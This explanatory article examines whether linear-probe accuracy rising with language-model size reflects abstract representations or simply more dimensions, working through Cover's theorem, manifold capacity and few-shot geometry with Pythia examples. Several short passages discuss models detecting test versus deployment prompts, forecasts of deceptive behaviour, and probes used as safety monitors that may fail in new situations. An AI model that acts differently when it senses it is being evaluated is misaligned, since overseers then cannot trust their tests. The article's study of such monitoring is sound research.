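# Does rising probe accuracy in larger language models show abstraction or only more dimensions?

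## Linear probes, model width and the two explanations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about a concept. The concept might be whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If this is enough to predict the concept on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that takes almost no further computation to extract.

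The same kinds of probe are often more accurate on larger language models. A common explanation is that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, in a way that holds across many situations. Another possible explanation is that larger models' internal representations have more dimensions, which can make it easier for a probe to separate two groups, whether or not the grouping is meaningful.

### Hidden states and width

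A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the number of coordinates in it is the model's width.

A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 320 hidden states, so a researcher has to choose which ones to probe. Many use the last token's state. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that only this state has information about the whole sequence, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

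Width usually grows with model size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built for research on this sort of question, with every size trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model has 70 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) and 512 coordinates per hidden state. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has 2,560 coordinates, the 6.9-billion model has 4,096, and the 12-billion model has 5,120. Across the family, width grows tenfold while the parameter count grows about 170-fold.

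Width is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, which may be far more than the model needs. Cheng and colleagues studied five models with 4,096 coordinates each and estimated that the hidden states lay near a curved surface with an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten. Roughly that many numbers would locate a point on the surface. Doubling the width therefore does not necessarily give a probe twice as much to use.

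### One probe, step by step

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a model's hidden state can be used to predict, before the model answers, whether it will recall a fact. They took facts about football players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and wrote prompts that stop just before the answer, such as the name of a film's director. They labelled a prompt "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely continuations than among the least likely 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true.

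Next they ran the model on each prompt and saved the hidden state of the final token at every layer. In Pythia 12B that means 5,120 numbers per prompt per layer. They set aside 30 per cent of the prompts and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

*w* is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and *b* is a single constant. The label *y* is 1 for "known" and 0 for "forgotten". Fitting the probe adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] over the training prompts, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. The fitted probe then scores prompts that were not used in training.

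A wider model gives the probe more adjustable numbers, 2,561 for Pythia 2.8B and 5,121 for Pythia 12B, so the larger model gets a more flexible classifier even if its representations are no better. Some researchers use a simpler method. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtract the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and use the difference as *w*. Because this method involves no optimisation, it has less room to exploit spare coordinates, though *w* still has one entry for each of them.

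Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the probe labels correctly. Held-out accuracy is the same share for examples it was not trained on, and it is the figure that matters because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training set. Both depend on the threshold and on how common each label is. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

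Probe results may rise with model size on one measure but not on another. The table lists the model widths from Biderman and colleagues alongside the held-out results from Tamoyan and colleagues.

| Pythia model | Width | Held-out accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
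| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

The largest of the four models has the lowest raw accuracy, but the gain over baseline rises with each increase in model size. Tamoyan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations. The AUROC results support a weaker claim. AUROC rises sharply between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the differences beyond that are well within the reported standard deviations of about 0.05.

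The gain over the baseline is unreliable here because the labels come from each model's own predictions, so their balance shifts with model size. Pythia 12B has 0.46 "known" prompts for every "forgotten" one. A probe that always answered "forgotten" would therefore be right about 68 per cent of the time, which is close to the baseline in the table. As the labels become more balanced, the baseline drops by 15 points, which leaves the probe more room to beat it. Overfitting does not explain the gain, since training and held-out accuracy stay within a point of each other in all four models.

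### Decodable, abstract, used

Writers on probes often merge three claims: that a linear probe can decode a label, that the model codes the label the same way across contexts, and that the model uses it. A toy case shows how the first two differ. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose inputs are triangles and circles, each either red or blue. In a toy version where the hidden states have three coordinates and the third codes colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), we can compare two ways of coding shape.

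| Picture | Consistent code | Colour-dependent code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Red triangle | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Blue triangle | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Under either code, a probe can identify the shape every time by testing whether the sum of the first two coordinates exceeds one half. A probe trained only on red pictures learns to rely on the first coordinate. Under the consistent code, it also works on blue pictures without retraining. Under the colour-dependent code, the first coordinate is 0 for both blue shapes, so the probe gives both the same answer and scores 50 per cent.

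Abstraction, in the sense that matters for probes, means coding a concept along nearly the same direction whatever the context. There are two standard ways to measure it. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a probe trained in some contexts and tested in others, like the red-trained probe facing blue pictures. The parallelism score compares directions without training a classifier. Following Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, let *u*(red) be the average hidden state for one red shape minus the average for the other, and define *u*(blue) likewise. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

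α = *u*(red) · *u*(blue) / (‖*u*(red)‖ ‖*u*(blue)‖)

The consistent code above has α = 1, and the colour-dependent code has α = 0.

The usual held-out accuracy does not distinguish the two explanations. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, using neurons where a probe uses a model's coordinates. If each experimental condition sits at a random location in the space of firing rates, a linear decoder can learn any grouping of the conditions, given enough neurons and not too much noise. It will also succeed on held-out trials, because they come from conditions included in its training, but it falls to chance on new conditions. Fascianelli and colleagues saw something close to this in one of two monkeys performing a rule-based task. While the cue was on the screen, a decoder could recover the rule from that monkey's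 prefrontal neurons, but its cross-condition generalisation was at chance.

High dimensionality and abstraction can occur together. Bernardi and colleagues found both in their recordings. Several variables were in an abstract format, and the geometry still let a linear decoder read out many other groupings. A larger language model could likewise be more abstract and also make it easier for a linear probe to separate arbitrary groupings.

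Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a hidden state may contain leftover information that no later layer uses. A model can also do much worse than a probe when asked directly for the same information. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed models for the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts. The best probe of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached an AUROC of 0.792, but when the model was asked which kind of prompt it had been given, it was right 47.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

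Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction *w* from the hidden state *h*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, and checks whether the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the model relied on the information. If the output does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

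Even a probe with perfect accuracy may have found a different concept from the one intended. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100 per cent accuracy. Differences in task format accounted for all of this accuracy. The model's reasoning did not vary by type, and causal experiments showed no functional link between the clusters and the reasoning.

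### What each explanation predicts

If held-out accuracy rises with model size, the abstraction account is that larger models code the concept along a more consistent direction. The dimension account is that the probe has more coordinates to work with, which makes arbitrary groupings easier to separate, as Cover's theorem (1965) makes precise. Extra dimensions alone don't fully explain success on new examples, since memorising noise does not help there. Overlap between the training and test sentences could explain the rest, because if they share templates, topics or vocabulary, a mix of context-specific cues will carry over from one to the other.

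In their pure forms the accounts disagree about things that researchers can measure.

| Measurement, repeated as models grow | If abstraction drives the rise | If extra dimensions drive the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on randomly assigned labels | Roughly flat | Rises along with the real task |
| Accuracy on untrained networks of the same widths | No comparable rise | A similar rise |
| Accuracy after reducing all models to the same number of dimensions | Larger models keep their lead | The lead shrinks or disappears |
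| Accuracy in contexts absent from the probe's training data | Rises | Roughly flat |

Real models may well show a mix of the results in the two columns. They may also fit neither column, because width is only one of the things that change with size. The most mundane alternative is that larger models hold more information. A model that never learned which cities are in France cannot have that fact in its hidden states, and a probe will be more accurate on a larger model that did learn it. Probe accuracy could rise for this reason while random-label accuracy and transfer both stay flat, in which case neither account would be right.

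Training data often changes too. The Pythia models hold it constant, but a curve that mixes families from different developers does not.

Depth can also inflate the accuracy reported for larger models. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 12B has 36, and researchers commonly report the best layer for each model, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck. With a meaningless label and 400 balanced test examples, the size of Manek's test set, each layer's accuracy would scatter around 50 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the layers were independent, the best of 6 would average about 53 per cent and the best of 36 about 55. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours the deeper model.

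Probing every model at the same relative depth does not solve the problem, because the best layer differs between models. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for whether an answer is correct performed best at the final layer in the GPT-2 family and at 46 to 75 per cent of the way through larger models. Manek found a larger shift in Qwen 2.5, where the best layer was about 96 per cent of the way through the 1.5-billion-parameter model but about 3 per cent of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one.

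The Pythia family offers partial controls. Its 1.0B and 1.4B models are both 2,048 coordinates wide but have 16 and 24 layers, so extra width cannot explain a gain in probe accuracy from one to the other. Its 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, so a gain between them cannot come from having more layers to choose from.

### Why the cause of the trend matters

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law to the best probe from each of 15 models and wrote that it allows forecasts of deceptive behaviour in future larger models. Extending the curve is at least reasonable if it rises because larger models form a more general notion of being tested. But if it rises because the activation vectors have more dimensions, extending it predicts how separable a wide network's activations will be, and little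 about what the network will understand.

The two explanations predict different results when capability and width change separately. A developer can make a model more capable by training it for longer or on better data, without adding dimensions. If width drives the trend, probe accuracy would then stop rising even as the model's ability improved. A wider model that was no more capable could also get a better probe score and be mistaken for a more perceptive one.

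The distinction also matters in practice to anyone who wants to use a probe as a safety monitor, because a monitor is most useful in situations that its builders did not think to include in the training set. A probe can score highly on held-out examples from familiar situations even if the model uses a code like the colour-dependent one in the toy case. That probe worked on every picture until it was trained on red pictures and tested on a blue one.

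## Why more dimensions make arbitrary labels separable

There are 2^*N* ways to divide *N* examples into two groups, and each way is called a dichotomy. Ten sentences have 1,024 dichotomies, most of which group sentences that have nothing in common. A linear probe can reproduce a dichotomy exactly only if a flat boundary separates one group's hidden states from the other's. Such a dichotomy is called linearly separable. As the number of dimensions grows, the share of dichotomies that are linearly separable rises from almost none to almost all.

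The information theorist Thomas Cover used a classical geometric result to count the separable dichotomies in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). He traced the result to Ludwig Schläfli, who had counted the regions into which planes through a common point cut a space, in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force. Cover's examples could be objects of any kind, as long as a fixed set of measurements turned each one into a vector. For a sentence, that vector can be a language model's hidden state.

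### Cover's count

Let *d* be the number of free weights in the probe, including the constant *b*, so that *d* is 2,049 at width 2,048. (Appending a 1 to every hidden state turns *b* into an ordinary weight.) Write B(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, which is zero when *k* exceeds *n*. The number of separable dichotomies of *N* points is

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 [B(*N* − 1, 0) + B(*N* − 1, 1) + … + B(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)]

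The formula holds for points in general position, which means that any *d* or fewer of the extended vectors are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In a plane, this means that no three points lie on a line. Randomly scattered points are in general position with probability one. The count doesn't otherwise depend on where the points are, so any two sets of 50 points in general position in the same space have the same number of separable dichotomies.

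The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out in a page. Take a separable dichotomy of the first *N* points and add a new point. If some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift of the boundary puts the point on either side, so the old dichotomy yields two new ones. If no separating boundary passes through it, its side is already fixed and the old dichotomy yields only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one free weight, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) of the old dichotomies yield two. Hence

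*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1)

A single point can go in either group, so *C*(1, *d*) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly from there produces the binomial sum.

### Four pictures

The toy case of red and blue circles and triangles has four points and so 16 dichotomies. Both of its codes use three coordinates, but in the consistent code the second coordinate is always 0, so the pictures sit at the corners of a square in a plane. A probe in a plane has three free weights. It can label the first three corners in all 8 ways. For 6 of those, the dividing line can pass through the fourth corner, so a slight shift of the line can give that corner either label. The total is 8 + 6 = 14, which matches the formula's 2 × (1 + 3 + 3).

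The two missing dichotomies are exclusive-or (XOR) and the same grouping with the labels swapped. XOR puts the red triangle and the blue circle in one group and the red circle and the blue triangle in the other. Each pair of opposite corners of the square adds up to the same vector, (1, 0, 1), so the probe's scores for the two groups must have the same total. The scores in one group therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the scores in the other are both below it.

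The colour-dependent code moves the blue triangle from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), which takes it out of the plane containing the other three points. The probe now has four useful weights, so the number of separable labelings is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16. It can separate XOR by computing the first coordinate minus the second plus the third, which gives 1 for the red triangle and the blue circle and 0 for the other two pictures. In this example, the code without abstraction supports more linear readouts than the abstract one. A third coordinate that copied the first would not help, because the points would still lie in a plane and the probe still couldn't separate XOR.

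### 2,400 sentences and the threshold

Dividing *C*(*N*, *d*) by 2^*N* gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Suppose a researcher has 2,400 training sentences in general position and labels each one by tossing a coin. At width 1,024, the chance that the labelling is separable equals the chance of getting at most 1,024 heads in 2,399 tosses. The average number of heads is 1,199.5 and the standard deviation is about 24.5, so 1,024 heads is about seven standard deviations below average.

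For large *N*, Orhan's normal approximation amounts to Φ((2*d* − *N*) / √*N*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows its values for the 2,400 sentences.

| Width | Free weights, *d* | (2*d* − *N*) / √*N* | Chance that a random labelling is separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 513 | −28.0 | Practically 0 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | −7.1 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 1,150 | 1,151 | −2.0 | 2% |
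| 1,199 | 1,200 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 1,251 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 2,048 | 2,049 | 34.7 | Practically 1 |

The chance is exactly one half when *N* = 2*d*, and Cover called 2*d* the separating capacity of the classifier. His result confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford that a linear classifier can fit, on average, two randomly labelled patterns per adjustable weight before it fails. As the dataset grows, the range of widths over which the chance rises becomes narrower relative to the threshold. With 2,400 sentences, the chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent between widths of about 1,168 and 1,230, compared with roughly 8 and 14 for 24 sentences.

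A comparison of model sizes can easily cross this threshold, because researchers usually keep the dataset fixed while the width changes. Pythia 70M has a width of 512, which gives a probe a capacity of 1,026 examples, while Pythia 12B has a width of 5,120 and a capacity of 10,242. With 5,000 training examples in general position, a probe on the larger model would be able to fit random labels, but a probe on the smaller one would not.

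Training accuracy rises well before the threshold. For a least-squares probe fitted to random labels, expected training accuracy is about Φ(√(*d* / (*N* − *d*))), if no single example has an unusually large influence on the fit. For the 2,400 sentences, that is 70 per cent at width 512 and 81 per cent at width 1,024, although an exact fit is not possible at either width.

The threshold of two examples per weight applies to balanced labels. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, note that the capacity for random points grows roughly as 1 / (*f* |ln *f*|) when a small fraction *f* of the points has the rarer label. At one positive example in a hundred, the capacity is roughly 20 examples per dimension. A rare concept can therefore be perfectly separable in a fairly narrow model just because it is rare.

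### What real data change

Hidden states from real text are rarely in general position. They may span fewer dimensions than the model's width, as the square did in the toy case. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that the number of separable labelings for such points is at most *C*(*N*, *r*), where *r* is the number of dimensions the vectors span. If the 2,400 sentences spanned 900 dimensions both in a model of width 1,024 and in one of width 2,048, random labels would be practically inseparable in both.

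A low intrinsic dimension, like the one Cheng and colleagues estimated, does not impose the same limit, because a curved surface can span many more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. One number locates a point on a helix, but four random points on it almost never lie in one plane, so a probe can separate them under all 16 possible assignments of two labels. Häberle and Bölcskei found that the capacity for data on such a surface is twice the number of dimensions spanned by its flattest part. This is a worst-case figure because it has to cover samples that fall entirely in that part.

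In Cover's count, a direction with almost no variance also counts as much as any other, because the boundary may pass arbitrarily close to the points. A probe with a penalty on large weights cannot easily use such directions. Chung and colleagues give Elizabeth Gardner's formula for the capacity when every point must be at least a set distance from the boundary. If that distance is one standard deviation of the scores that a randomly oriented probe would give, the capacity falls from 2 points per dimension to about 0.52, so 2,400 random labels need about 4,600 dimensions instead of 1,200.

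Repeated tokens can raise or lower the threshold. In many models, every occurrence of a token has the same vector before the first layer. If two occurrences have different labels, no probe on those vectors can separate them at any width. If all occurrences of a word share one random label, as in probing control tasks, the repeats add no constraint. A sample of 2,400 tokens with only 600 distinct words would then reach capacity at 300 weights.

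In later layers, the same word has somewhat different hidden states in different sentences. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, extended Cover's recursion to pairs of related points that must share a label. The capacity depends on the cosine similarity ρ between the two points of a pair. For large *d*, the number of pairs per weight is approximately

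2 / (3 − 2ψ), where ψ = (2/π) arctan √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

ψ is the probability that a random boundary through the origin leaves both points on the same side. The capacity is 2 pairs per weight if the two points coincide, 1.26 if their cosine similarity is 0.6, and 1 if they are unrelated. For 2,400 sentences in 1,200 such pairs, the threshold is 600, about 950 or 1,200 weights respectively. When Rotondo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random pairs, the results matched the theory, and the approximation was accurate to within 1 per cent with as few as five dimensions.

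### From points to clouds

A concept usually covers far more than two hidden states. The word "river" has one for each context in which it could occur, and a useful probe has to put all of them on the same side of its boundary. Chung and colleagues call such a set of states a manifold, and define manifold capacity as the largest number of randomly labelled manifolds per dimension that a linear classifier can separate with high probability.

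They bounded this capacity by considering two extremes. If each cloud shrinks to a point, Cover's theorem applies and the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each cloud expands to fill an endless flat sheet with *D* dimensions. A probe can give a whole sheet one label only if its weights ignore every direction within the sheet. For *P* sheets at random orientations in *n* dimensions, this uses up *PD* dimensions and leaves *n* − *PD* for telling the sheets apart. By Cover's threshold, *P* can then be at most 2(*n* − *PD*), which gives

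*P* / *n* = 2 / (1 + 2*D*)

With ten-dimensional clouds, the lower limit is 2/21 of the width, or about 98 clouds at width 1,024 and 195 at width 2,048. The upper limits at those widths are 2,048 and 4,096. Real clouds have a finite size, and their capacity falls between these limits. Chung and colleagues found that it is close to the capacity of balls with a suitably defined radius and dimension. Small clouds behave much like points, up to a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*D*.

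In this theory, doubling the width doubles the number of separable clouds if their shape stays the same. Shrinking or flattening the clouds also makes more of them separable, without extra width. Manifold capacity is the number of separable clouds per dimension, so it stays constant when only the width grows. A higher manifold capacity in a larger model would therefore suggest that the clouds' geometry has changed, though not necessarily because of abstraction.

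### Fitting labels and predicting them

Random labels are a useful reference case for interpreting a probe, because they show how well it can fit labels that mean nothing. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's approach assumes all labellings are equally probable, which does not hold in practice, and judges such theories almost useless to the field. The objection is fair if the aim is instead to predict how well a classifier will learn a real category such as grammaticality, which is hardly a random draw from the 2^2,400 ways of labelling 2,400 sentences.

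Greater width helps a probe fit random labels, but it doesn't help the probe predict new ones. Suppose the researcher also tosses a coin for each of 400 test sentences. At width 2,048, a probe can fit all 2,400 training labels. But each test label is independent of the sentence's hidden state, the training labels and the probe's weights, so the probe has a 50 per cent chance of predicting it correctly. Expected held-out accuracy is therefore 50 per cent at any width, even though training accuracy rises with width.

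Cover also asked how far a separable training set determines the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training set could put it in different groups. For a separable dichotomy chosen at random in a high-dimensional space, nearly every new point is ambiguous as long as *N* is below 2*d*. Above that, the ambiguous share is about *d* / (*N* − *d*). With 2,400 training sentences, the share is 27 per cent at width 512, 75 per cent at width 1,024 and practically 100 per cent at width 2,048. A perfect fit to the training set is thus much weaker evidence in a wide model than in a narrow one.

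A probe may still classify an ambiguous point correctly. Examples of a real category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the groups. Both can help training find a good boundary among those that fit, but Cover's analysis leaves both out. They cannot help predict labels set by independent coin tosses, so Cover's theorem alone cannot account for held-out accuracy that rises with model size.

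## When extra width raises accuracy on new examples

Unlike coin tosses, real labels depend on the text, so extra coordinates can raise held-out accuracy even if the model has no general code for the concept. Whether they raise or lower it depends mainly on what they contain and how many labeled examples the probe is trained on.

### Random features

Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates, one for the sentence's subject and one for its verb, each 0 for singular and 1 for plural. "The dog barks" is (0, 0) and "The dogs bark" is (1, 1), both grammatical. "The dog bark" is (0, 1) and "The dogs barks" is (1, 0), both ungrammatical. This is the XOR grouping again, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sentence types correctly.

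If the two coordinates are *s* and *v*, we can add a third, max(0, *s* + *v* − 1), which is 1 if subject and verb are both plural and 0 otherwise. The score *s* + *v* − 2 max(0, *s* + *v* − 1) is 0 for the grammatical types and 1 for the ungrammatical ones. The probe now works on new sentences, including ones with unfamiliar nouns and verbs. Yet no coordinate represents agreement, and the new one marks only one of the four types.

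Random weights would usually work just as well. The third coordinate could be max(0, *as* + *bv* + *c*), with *a*, *b* and *c* drawn at random. The probe can then separate the types unless *as* + *bv* + *c* is positive for all four or negative for all four. One random coordinate may fail, but the chance that every one fails shrinks quickly as more are added. The nonlinear step is essential because the probe can already form any weighted sum of the other coordinates, so adding such a sum as a new coordinate would not help.

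Coordinates like these are called random features. A kernel classifier labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples, and it can draw curved boundaries that no linear probe can. In *Random features for large-scale kernel machines* (2008), Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht approximated the similarity function with random cosine features, so that a linear classifier on those features closely approximates the kernel classifier. The typical error in the similarity is proportional to 1/√*n* for *n* features, so quadrupling the number of features halves the error.

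The layers of a language model also apply nonlinear functions to mixtures of coordinates. A wider model may therefore provide more random features for a probe to use, even where the model has not learned to use them itself. This is one reason to probe randomised transformers as well.

### Words that training and test sentences share

Test sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences, and a wide enough probe can learn a separate answer for each word. In an example with 600 distinct, equally frequent words, each word has the same vector wherever it occurs and a label decided by one coin toss. The least-squares formula for random labels, applied to the 600 words, gives a training accuracy of 67 per cent at width 100, 84 per cent at width 300 and 100 per cent at width 599.

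A new occurrence of a training word has the same vector and label, so accuracy on held-out occurrences equals training accuracy. Extra width alone raises it by 33 points, even though the labels are meaningless. Accuracy on words outside the training set stays at 50 per cent.

Many real labels have a component of this kind. A sentence containing "excellent" probably comes from a favourable review, and a probe that can fit many word-specific weights can learn hundreds of such cues without using a general representation of sentiment. Researchers can limit the effect by keeping the key words of the test set out of the training set.

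### Noisy coordinates and scarce labels

Every extra coordinate also gives the probe another weight to estimate. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, work out the cost for least-squares regression, in a study of models of neural recordings. One of *p* coordinates contains the signal, with a variance of 1, and the rest are noise. The regression has *k* training examples, and the value it learns to predict is the signal plus measurement noise of variance σ². If *k* is larger than *p*, and both are large, the noise coordinates and the uncertainty they cause add an expected squared error of

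σ² *p* / (*k* − *p*)

With 1,000 labels, the extra error is 0.11σ² for 100 coordinates, σ² for 500 and 9σ² for 900. The size of the noise coordinates does not affect this error, because least squares can rescale any coordinate.

The variance of the coordinates matters once there are more coordinates than labels. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. This favours high-variance coordinates, where a small weight has a large effect on the score. With two coordinates per label and no measurement noise, Dabholkar and Barak's formula gives a squared error of 0.02 if each noise coordinate has a tenth of the signal's variance, 0.5 if the variances are equal and 1.65 if the noise has ten times the variance. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

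Most probes also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights. For uncorrelated coordinates, a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights multiplies each least-squares weight by about *kv* / (*kv* + λ), where *k* is the number of labels and *v* is the coordinate's variance. With 1,000 labels and λ = 100, a coordinate of variance 1 keeps 91 per cent of its weight, while one of variance 0.01 keeps 9 per cent. The penalty reduces the effect of many low-variance noise coordinates, but it also suppresses any signal in low-variance coordinates. A probe could therefore score higher on a larger model just because the same information lies in a higher-variance direction.

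Width need not matter if the probe's weights are capped. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove a bound on how far a probe's held-out error can exceed its training loss. The main term is 2Λρ/√*n*, where Λ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, ρ is the radius of a ball that contains the hidden states and *n* is the number of training examples. Width affects this term only through ρ, which grows if the new coordinates spread the states further apart.

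### The few-shot formula

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, give a formula that brings signal and noise together. It applies to a prototype classifier, which averages *m* labelled examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. This is a linear probe that uses the difference between the averages as its weights, like Li and Kim's, with the threshold halfway between them. Its accuracy on new examples of class *a*, against class *b*, is about Φ(SNR), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

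SNR = ½ [*S* + (*R*_b² / *R*_a² − 1) / *m*] / √(1 / (*Dm*) + *O*_b / *m* + *O*_a)

- *R*_a² is the mean squared distance of class *a*'s examples from their centre, and *R*_b² is the same for class *b*. The term containing their ratio is a bias against the more spread-out class, whose examples the classifier gets wrong more often. It is zero if the classes are equally spread.
- *S*, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by *R*_a².
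- *D* is the effective number of dimensions along which class *a* varies. It is the squared sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal variances give 10, and one dominant variance gives a value near 1, whatever the model's width.
- *O*_a and *O*_b measure the overlap between signal and noise. For equally spread classes, each is *S* times the share of that class's variance that lies along the line between the centres.

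For a given signal and overlap, a larger *D* raises accuracy. In many dimensions, a new example's distances to the training examples are close to their typical value, so an unlucky choice of training examples lowers accuracy less. This gain shrinks as *m* grows, because averaging more examples removes the same noise.

For example, a model might have 20 coordinates. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres differ by 0.67 on each coordinate. The squared distance between the centres is about 9 and *R*² is 20, so *S* = 9/20 = 0.45. *D* is 20, and a twentieth of the variance lies along the line between the centres, so each overlap is 0.45/20 = 0.0225.

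Because both classes vary along the same directions, the SNR includes a smaller term that Sorscher and colleagues leave out of the short formula. Kishida calls it the noise-noise overlap in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*. For two identical clouds, it adds another 1/(*Dm*) under the square root. With five labels per class, SNR = 0.225 / √(0.02 + 0.027) = 1.04, and accuracy is 85 per cent.

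Now widen the model to 100 coordinates in three different ways.

| Model | *S* | *D* | Accuracy, 5 labels per class | Accuracy, 100 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 coordinates | 0.45 | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Plus 80 copies (four of each coordinate) | 0.45 | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Plus 80 coordinates of pure noise | 0.09 | 100 | 74% | 91% |
| Plus 80 coordinates with new evidence | 0.45 | 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

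In the last row, the centres also differ by 0.67 on each new coordinate, and each coordinate has its own independent noise, so the new coordinates add evidence about the label. That evidence could be word cues or random features that happen to correlate with the label in this dataset, and the accuracy would be the same as if the model had learned the concept.

The formula describes real networks well, at least for images. Sorscher and colleagues tested it on ResNet50, an image-recognition network with 2,048 features in the layer they used. With five pictures per class, the prototype classifier distinguished pairs of categories that were new to the network with 98.6 per cent accuracy. An untrained copy with the same number of features averaged 56 per cent. A classifier that also accounted for the spread of the examples did no better than the prototype classifier with up to about eight examples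 per class, but did better with more.

They also calculated what happens if the classifier reads only *M* of the network's features:

SNR(*M*) = SNR(∞) / √(1 + *D* / *M*)

In ResNet50, *D* is about 35. At that value, if a probe's accuracy would be 93.3 per cent with unlimited features, it would be 92.7 per cent with 512 features (the width of Pythia 70M) and 93.2 per cent with 5,120 (the width of Pythia 12B). If the larger model's hidden state were just a bigger sample of the same features, with a similar *D*, its extra width would raise probe accuracy by about half a percentage point. A bigger rise would require a change in the geometry or a much higher *D*.

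The geometry can change in ways that have little to do with a clearer concept. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris applied the same theory to brain scans and artificial networks in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2024). Differences in few-shot accuracy came from the distance between class centres across regions of visual cortex, but from the number of dimensions across most layers of the artificial networks. The network result compares layers, not models of different sizes.

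### The lesson from sentence encoders

Researchers met the width problem before today's language models, when they compared sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The standard test was to train a logistic regression on the vectors. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *NO TRAINING REQUIRED*, asked how much of an encoder's score came from its training. They started from ready-made word vectors with 300 coordinates. For one set of sentence vectors, they pooled the word vectors, combining them coordinate by coordinate. For another, they multiplied each word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 coordinates before pooling. They compared both with InferSent, an encoder that also produces 4,096 coordinates but was trained on labelled pairs of sentences.

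| Task (accuracy, %) | Pooled word vectors, 300 | Random projection, 4,096 | InferSent, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 81.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
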